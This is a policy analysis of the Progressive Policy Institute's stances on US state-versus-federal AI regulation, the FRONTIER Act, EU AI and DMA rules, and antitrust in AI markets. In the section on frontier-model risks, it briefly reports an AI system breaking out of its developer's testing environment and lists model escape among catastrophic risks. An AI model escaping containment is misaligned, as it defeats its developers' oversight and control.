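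Fung replies that copyright, legal liability and the provenance of content can only truly be settled at the federal level. He is right about copyright, which is already federal law. Liability is a poor example, because American courts decide most negligence and product-defect cases under state law. He also has a fair point about people whose states never act.

Both sides say the public supports them. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, state legislators cited a poll in which 82% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The poll is evidence that voters want regulation, but it is little evidence that they want it from the states. PPI also wants a federal law, but the two sides disagree about whether states should stop regulating AI before one exists.

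Third Way, another centrist Democratic group, takes the opposite position from PPI on this point. Whittaker, speaking for the group in *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, said Congress should first set safety standards and "only then" deal with the patchwork of state laws.

### From the Senate vote to the FRONTIER Act

Senators shortened the House moratorium from ten years to five in a compromise, then voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from the budget bill. The vote does not show how much support PPI's plan had in the Senate. A senator who agreed with everything in Fung's paper would have had good reason to vote for removal, because the provision was still in a budget bill and still set no federal rules.

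Supporters of a moratorium tried again that autumn, but Congress did not pass one, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that conflicted with the administration's aims, according to EPI's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The order does not itself preempt any state law, as VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so the administration needed courts or Congress to do it. In March 2026, Trump asked Congress for a framework overriding state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’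 Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026).

The most serious answer was the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its main safety provisions concern **frontier models**, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which the draft identifies by the computing power used to train them.

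| | House provision, May 2025 | PPI's proposal, June 2025 | Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years | Three years |
| State laws affected | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | "State AI regulation", not further defined | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models |
| Federal duties on developers | None | None during the pause; a comprehensive law to follow | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day |

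The draft and PPI's plan both use a three-year period, but that is not evidence that PPI influenced the draft. Trahan attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The most important difference from PPI's plan is that the draft would impose federal duties in the same act that restrained the states. If the preemption expired after three years, the federal rules would remain.

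The draft's critics focused on how many state laws it would override. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law barred the state from giving. By the same logic, a state rule on what chatbots may tell children could be struck down if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Two weeks after the draft's release, more than 130 groups, including unions and consumer advocates, asked congressional leaders to reject it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

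The sponsors introduced another, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by federally licensed inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, gave the bill a mixed review in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists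 the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

PPI appears to have published no position on the December order, the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. Fung's 2025 criteria would seem to favour a bipartisan bill that sets national rules through ordinary legislation, but this is an inference, not an endorsement by PPI.

### The federal rules PPI does support

In his paper, Fung describes the national law he wants in general terms, as a framework that ensures transparency, freedom to experiment, competition and safeguards against abuse. PPI has been more specific about two narrower subjects.

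The Progressive Policy Institute wants a national safety reporting system for driverless cars. The public would see a dashboard comparing the crash rates of autonomous vehicles with those of human drivers, and regulators would have a detailed database built on common definitions. Fung, who wrote the proposal with two colleagues, argues that isolated incidents now shape public opinion more than data does. The system would require companies to disclose their safety records without prescribing how a car must drive, and states could keep their own traffic and licensing rules.

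Fung wants states to act on autonomous vehicles in the meantime. When the Nevada Current asked him about the state's slow progress on rules for them, he advised legislators to settle questions of safety, taxation and liability before the cars became common. The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with a general pause on state AI laws, and an undefined moratorium could have stopped Nevada from following it.

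The other proposal concerns children's use of smartphone apps, including AI apps. PPI supports the Parents Over Platforms Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jake Auchincloss and Erin Houchin, over the rival App Store Accountability Act. Under Parents Over Platforms, app stores would check age at download, and developers would check it again for features that differ for adults and minors. Users could declare their own age, and parents would decide whether to share a child's age with developers. PPI says the rival bill would make every adult hand over identity documents to download even a weather app, and would ask parents for consent so often that they would stop reading the requests.

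Google, which funds PPI, runs one of the two main app stores and would bear much of the burden of the bill PPI opposes. But Meta has backed age checks by app stores, so the technology companies with ties to PPI have different interests here. PPI's privacy objection also has merit regardless of its funding. A federal judge blocked a similar Texas law as "exceedingly overbroad". House Republicans nevertheless left the Parents Over Platforms Act out of their child-safety package, and PPI urged the committee to adopt Auchincloss's amendment restoring it.

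### Severe risks from frontier models

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its examples include a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. Fung discusses none of these in his paper. He prefers a three-year pause to a ten-year one because new dangers may appear that policymakers cannot yet foresee, and he writes that "It is essential to take these threats seriously". He doesn't say what a developer should have to do about such threats, and neither does PPI in its 2026 posts on robots, data centers, child safety and driverless cars.

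The omission was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now. When Houchin joined the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, she cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Houchin also sponsors the child-safety bill PPI supports.

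Light-touch regulation is weakest against catastrophic risks. A court can order compensation for a worker whom a biased hiring tool rejected, but no developer could compensate for the deaths from an engineered disease. PPI could support rules against catastrophe without abandoning its principles. Published safety plans and incident reports are forms of transparency, which Fung says he wants, and the size thresholds would exempt the start-ups whose experiments PPI wants to protect. PPI's new AI policy fellow on Capitol Hill may work on the subject, but for now PPI has no detailed public position on it.

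### After the November 2026 elections

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even with Democrats about to control both houses of Congress, though a federal standard could follow. Any such standard may well be a minimum that states can exceed. In April, Biometric Update predicted in *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* that a Democratic Congress would favour a federal law that preserved stronger state rules. Such a law would give PPI the national law it asked for but keep much of the variation it complained about. Trump, who wants state laws overridden, could veto it.

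Representative Ted Lieu said the House Democrats' commission on AI would propose its own framework by the end of 2026, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the trillion-dollar privacy estimate, describes two possible majorities. An alliance of progressives and populist Republicans would restrain AI companies, while one of pragmatists in both parties would speed up adoption. PPI's work on robotics and data centers places it close to the pragmatists, and it already has fellows with the New Democrats whose votes such a majority would need. The FRONTIER Act is the closest the pragmatists have to a finished bill on frontier safety, but it expires with the current Congress in early January unless both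 houses pass it. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House run by Democrats.

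## European digital rules and antitrust

PPI advised on European AI rules four years before it asked Congress to pause American ones. On March 31, 2021, three weeks before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, PPI released *Encouraging AI adoption by EU SMEs*, by Caleb Watney, then its director of innovation policy, and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics. Watney and Auer (2021) examined how to get small and medium-sized firms, which make up 99% of European businesses, to adopt AI.

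### The 2021 paper

Watney and Auer argued that large companies had pulled ahead of small ones partly because they could afford to build their own software, and that AI sold as an online service could narrow the gap. A small manufacturer that cannot afford a purchasing department could rent a tool that finds new suppliers when a shipment fails. Regulation widens the gap, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and a large firm can spread it over more customers. They cited a study that found that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, raised concentration among suppliers of website technology by 17%.

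They advised the EU to open more government datasets and to pay firms for data that others could then share, since forcing companies to hand over data would weaken their reason to collect it. They wanted the EU to clarify its existing rules, rely on the regulators for medicine, finance and transport, and make it easier for injured people to bring class actions before it passed new AI law. They also warned against taxes and trade measures aimed at foreign platforms, from which most small European firms would get their AI. In the Progressive Policy Institute's *New Report from PPI Calls for EU to Support AI Innovation* (2021), Watney called for "working with rather than against US firms". That advice suits Google and Amazon, which fund PPI, but it also suits small European firms that want cheap AI tools.

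Watney and Auer were open to regulating AI. They praised the Commission's plan to sort AI by risk and asked it to judge particular uses instead of whole industries, so that a hospital's scheduling software would not face the same duties as its diagnostic software. They also preferred that regulators act on "actual, rather than merely hypothetical" harm. As with any enforcement after the fact, this carries the risk that a faulty diagnostic tool will harm patients before regulators act.

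### What PPI has said about the AI Act

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) has said very little about the EU's AI Act. Its 2023 paper *An Overview of Global AI Regulation and What's Next* describes the draft act alongside Canadian, Chinese and American rules. In it, PPI notes that the draft's definition of AI covered some tools not usually considered AI, accepts that some regulation is needed, and asks legislators to watch how stricter regimes affect innovation. PPI appears to have published no assessment of the act that the EU passed in 2024, so calling PPI an opponent of that law would be unsupported.

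The final act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. It defines many of these systems by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, which is close to what Watney and Auer had asked for. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* examines a similar delay, along with the timetable for technical standards and relief for small firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a turn to deregulation could weaken democratic oversight, and said Europe also needs an industrial policy to build its own AI companies.

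### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

PPI's economists think that it explains a good deal. In *Misguided Tech Legislation is Still a Bad Idea*, Mandel (2026) pointed out that European firms make up only 6 of the top 50 AI start-ups. Two months later, Fung and Mandel (2026), in *Can Japan’s Approach to Platform Regulation Inform the EU’s DMA Review?*, compared productivity growth in the industries closest to digital technology:

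| Industry | 2014–2019 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EU information and communication | 12% | 7% |
| US information | 28% | 31% |
| US computer systems design | 22% | 37% |

The gap widened, but the dates don't fit the explanation well. Fung and Mandel call 2014 to 2019 the period before the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The DMA's duties did not bind the largest platforms until March 2024, so they applied for less than a year of the second period. American productivity in these industries was already growing about twice as fast as Europe's in the first period. Watney and Auer traced the gap further back, to 1995–2005, when American firms invested more in information technology, and called the causes of Europe's decline "complex".

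They also reported a survey, published by the Commission in 2020, in which 57% of EU firms had trouble hiring people with the right skills for AI, while 29% named regulatory obstacles. Firms of every size cited a lack of outside funding more often than the need for new laws or regulation. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Fung and Mandel cite, put the EU's share of the venture capital raised worldwide at 5%, against 52% for the United States. Draghi also blamed heavy regulation and a single market still split along national lines. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* likewise finds that the barriers to competitiveness in AI "transcend regulation".

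Regulation is probably one of several causes, and it may matter most for small firms, as Watney and Auer argued. The lag existed before the AI Act was proposed, so the Act cannot have caused it.

### The DMA and Japan's smartphone law

The DMA is a competition law, and it sets ex ante duties for the largest platforms. Japan passed a narrower law for smartphones in 2024, which took full effect in December 2025. Fung and Mandel want the EU to learn from it on four points:

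| | DMA | Japan's law |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Users can install apps from rival stores and directly from websites | Users can install apps from rival stores, and platforms may insist on security protections |
| Children | No explicit exception for minors | Platforms may take measures to protect young users |
| Interoperability | Wide access to phone features and data, with narrow exceptions | Access in proportion to the competition problem, and platforms may refuse improper requests |
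| Intellectual property | New features open to rivals at launch, free of charge | Access can come later, and platforms may charge for it |

Fung and Mandel write that the DMA allows protections only for the integrity of the device or its operating system. But the act also lets a platform offer settings that help users protect themselves against unsafe outside apps, if the platform can justify them. Apple also checks apps for malware in the EU, even when users download them from a website. Fung and Mandel have a better point about payments. In Europe a developer can drop the platform's payment system, and with it the refunds and fraud checks that customers know, while in Japan it must offer that system next to its own.

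The comparison on children leaves out the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect minors and bans advertising to them based on profiling. Children in Europe therefore have legal protection even though the DMA does not address the issue. The DMA could still make it harder to impose age limits on apps from outside stores.

Interoperability means letting other companies' products work with a phone's features and data. On both interoperability and children, much of the paper's evidence comes from Apple, which the DMA regulates. Three of the paper's notes lead to one post that Apple published in September 2025. That post is the source for the claims that platforms had to allow apps with explicit content and that developers had asked for users' notifications and Wi-Fi history, as well as for Apple's forecast of more delayed features. The paper cites Reuters for the features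 that Apple has already delayed or withheld in Europe, such as Live Translation, but that article is about Apple's campaign to have the DMA repealed. Apple knows what developers ask of it, but it also decides when to release its own features and benefits if Europeans blame the law for delays.

The Commission refused to repeal the act and says it does not require companies to lower their privacy or security standards. A developer that receives personal data must still obey the GDPR. Even Portuese, who told a House committee that the DMA was a protectionist tool, acknowledged that its rules on interoperability and app stores had done some good.

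The fourth comparison raises a real question about incentives, because a company that must immediately open each new feature to rivals free of charge has less reason to develop it. Fung made an earlier version of the argument in *What Policymakers Can Learn from Japan and the EU* (2026), noting that Japanese users had not faced the same delays as Europeans. Japan's law had then been in full force for about seven weeks. He also called the European approach "no-exceptions". He and Mandel dropped that phrase in March, when they described the exceptions.

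Before Japan passed its law, the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) warned that alternative app stores might welcome developers who spend less on security. It now recommends a law that requires platforms to allow such stores. Clifford Chance's *New Japanese law promotes competition in the smartphone app market* (2024) describes that law as ex ante regulation similar to the DMA, and Truth on the Market's *Japan’s Experiment in Regulating Mobile Competition the European Way* attacks the law and the DMA for resting on the same premises. PPI can evidently accept narrow ex ante rules for large platforms. Early results in Japan are encouraging for developers, who had been paying commissions of 15% to 30%. According to CSIS's *Starting Up the Competition*, 70% of the Japanese smartphone games in one survey already use outside payment systems.

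The Commission has since applied the DMA directly to AI. On January 27, 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must make Android work with rival AI services and give other companies access to its search data. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market network EPICENTER, objects that this will make users less secure. Fung and Mandel do not discuss the proceedings, although the proceedings bear more closely on AI than anything in the comparison with Japan.

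### Two tests of one AI investment

American antitrust law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition and stops monopolists from shutting out rivals. Democrats disagree mainly about which harms should count. The **consumer welfare standard** judges mergers and business conduct by their effect on consumers, through price, output, quality and innovation. **Neo-Brandeisian antitrust**, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, aims to limit concentrated private power itself. *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, identifies Lina Khan, Jonathan Kanter and Tim Wu as the movement's central figures in the Biden administration. Diana Moss, PPI's director of competition policy, calls the movement "Anti-Monopoly".

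Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to spend most of the money on that company's servers. Under the consumer welfare standard, a regulator would ask whether the deal makes AI more expensive, worse or slower to improve. The deal might do so if the cloud company kept the developer's model off competing clouds or prevented other developers from getting enough chips. If the deal only gave the developer computing power it could not otherwise afford, the regulator would allow it. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, concludes that most such partnerships are an efficient division of labour.

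A neo-Brandeisian would worry about the same deal even if prices fell, because it gives the cloud company power over a possible rival and everyone who builds on that rival's model. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* proposes closer scrutiny of these partnerships and fixed rules, possibly including a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. A ban is easy to enforce, but it would cut off funding to developers that have few other ways to raise billions of dollars. Waiting for proof of harm would preserve that funding, but by then the developer might be unable to leave the partnership.

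### Moss on the Biden record

Moss defends the consumer welfare standard, but in a stronger form than the one conservative judges and officials applied from the 1970s. They looked almost entirely at short-term prices, she writes, and let companies excuse harmful mergers by promising savings. She thinks the neo-Brandeisians then mistook that narrow version for the real one and rejected the whole standard. She told The Atlantic (*A Sweeping Theory of Everything is Revolutionizing the Democratic Party*, 2026) that they treat antitrust as a tool for solving economic, political and social problems when it is a form of law enforcement.

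Her evidence is the Biden administration's record in court. In *“Anti-Monopoly” Antitrust Enforcement*, published that August, Moss (2026) calculates that the administration won 63% of the cases in which it asked a judge to block a merger, compared with 80% under Obama. It failed to block Meta's purchase of a maker of virtual reality fitness apps and Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision. She fears that such precedents will encourage similar deals and discourage future officials from challenging them.

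A win rate is a poor measure of how many mergers an administration stopped. An agency that wins 8 of 10 merger cases has a win rate of 80%, while one that wins 10 of 16 has a rate of about 63% but has blocked two more mergers. By Moss's own figures, the Biden administration sought injunctions at the highest rate in 30 years and had the highest rate of deals that companies abandoned before any complaint. Its win rate was about average for the five administrations she compares.

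She also argues that the focus on technology drew effort away from everyday prices. Companies abandoned mergers in food processing, groceries and petrol stations at a rate 8 percentage points below the average for all industries, though the rate for hospitals was 2 points above it. Those gaps could have other causes, such as weaker cases, and the administration did block the merger of the grocers Kroger and Albertsons. She reports that notified mergers in food, health care and transport grew by about 30% "year-over-year" from 2009 to 2024. This figure is hard to interpret, because compound growth at that rate would mean a fiftyfold increase. It is more likely an average of very uneven years.

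The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust as Anti-Oligarch Policy* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same period. It credits the Biden officials with trying to lower rents and free workers from contracts that barred them from joining competitors, and it calls for clear rules because the Trump administration has exploited flexible ones. Moss also condemns the current administration for using antitrust to reward allies and punish enemies. This complaint fits awkwardly with her defence of case-by-case judgement, since discretion gives officials more room for favours. She replies that a fixed threshold allows harmful conduct just below it and prohibits harmless conduct above it.

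### Mandel against the technology bill

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have restricted how the largest platforms favour their own products. It failed in 2022, and in his January 2026 post Mandel urged Congress not to revive it. He wrote that competition had intensified without it, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Databricks, xAI, Perplexity and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The American information and technology sector had grown 7.5% a year over two years while its prices fell, and it had added almost 900,000 jobs since 2019. Europe passed the DMA and grew slowly, and Mandel called the contrast "a type of natural experiment".

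It is a loose experiment because the two economies already differed so much. The list of start-ups is better evidence because it shows that newcomers could enter a market full of very large companies, though not that they can stay independent. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has since bought Cursor, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (December 2026). Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Mandel added that "some form of AI regulation is appropriate" but did not describe it.

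### Where PPI wants tougher enforcement

Mandel's post alone gives a misleading picture of PPI's position on antitrust. In December 2024, Moss published *Can Antitrust Be Doing More to Protect Consumers?*, on mergers and market power in the industries that drive household costs. In *Charting a Center-Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement*, which PPI released in July 2026, Moss asks Congress to make it easier for plaintiffs to win. She wants courts to presume that harmful vertical mergers, which join a supplier and its customer, are illegal. Merging companies that promised savings would have to prove afterwards that consumers received them.

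On September 3, 2026, PPI urged a federal court to reject the Justice Department's settlement with Live Nation, the concert promoter that owns Ticketmaster (Moss 2026, *PPI Urges Court to Reject Live Nation-Ticketmaster Settlement, Calls for Structural Breakup*). In its comments, the Progressive Policy Institute (2026) said that the settlement's rules were easy to evade and that independent venues would still fear retaliation if they used another ticket seller. More than 30 states had already won a verdict against the company and asked for the sale of Ticketmaster, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Seek Live Nation Breakup after Antitrust Win* (2026). PPI also challenged the food distributor Sysco's $29 billion purchase of Restaurant Depot, and in November it called a merger of two large railroads "too big to fix".

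### Competition in AI markets

Moss has written little about AI markets, mostly in passing. In the Progressive Policy Institute's *Antitrust Remedies and U.S. v. Google* (2025), she predicted that generative AI would set off another round of expansion by acquisition, like the one that built the big platforms. Officials had examined hundreds of those earlier deals and challenged very few. She also warned that selling Google's Chrome browser to "a major AI player" would raise serious antitrust concerns.

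A judge declined to order that sale in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app, among other products, and made Google share some search data. In *Court Highlights DOJ Overreach and Refocuses on Consumer Welfare*, Moss (2025) welcomed the decision and agreed with him that generative AI was changing search too quickly for a ten-year remedy. Moss thus treats AI mainly as a reason for antitrust restraint in an older market. Her 2026 papers do not address whether the supply of AI is itself too concentrated.

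Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) answer it directly. They divide AI into layers and find that some are already monopolies or controlled by a few companies. They argue that important parts of the industry are stable enough to regulate now, and that ex ante rules are likely to work better than antitrust suits. Such rules, they add, can help the smaller firms that build on the concentrated layers. In the published version (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024), they also doubt that open-source AI will supply the missing competition.

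The Open Markets Institute, a leading neo-Brandeisian group, models its approach on railroads, telephone networks and utilities. Its *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* proposes requiring AI companies to serve customers without discrimination and make their systems work with others. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) give the practical reason in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*: a start-up that builds a coding tool on another company's model may find that company selling its own coding tool, with faster service or a lower price.

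This argument is harder for PPI to dismiss because it is about growth. If start-ups hold back because a supplier could squeeze them, a rule against discrimination would encourage the experiments that PPI wants. The comparison with railroads is strongest for cloud computing, where the assets are expensive and slow to build, and weaker for models, where the leaders change often and a rule on access could soon be out of date.

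### Does PPI treat technology companies differently?

PPI wants a court to break up Live Nation but opposed the forced sale of Chrome. Moss wrote in the Google paper that rules on conduct "do not alter incentives to exercise market power", and gave Live Nation as the best example of such rules failing. Five months later she welcomed a Google decision that consisted largely of rules on conduct.

Moss has reasons for the distinction. Ticketmaster was a separate company until 2010, and years of conduct rules have already failed there. Google developed Chrome itself, and the buyers most able to run it would raise their own competition problems. Moss also thinks a search engine's users benefit from its scale. She does not defend everything Google did, and she called a ban on its default contracts essential. These reasons are respectable, and no evidence shows that Google's funding of PPI produced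 them. Still, she gives large technology companies the benefit of the doubt more often than she gives it to food distributors or railroads.

A cloud company's purchase of an AI model developer would be a fairer test than Chrome. It would join a supplier to its customer, and Moss wants courts to view such mergers with suspicion. PPI has not said whether it would apply her presumption to such a purchase, or to the large minority investments that are more common in AI.
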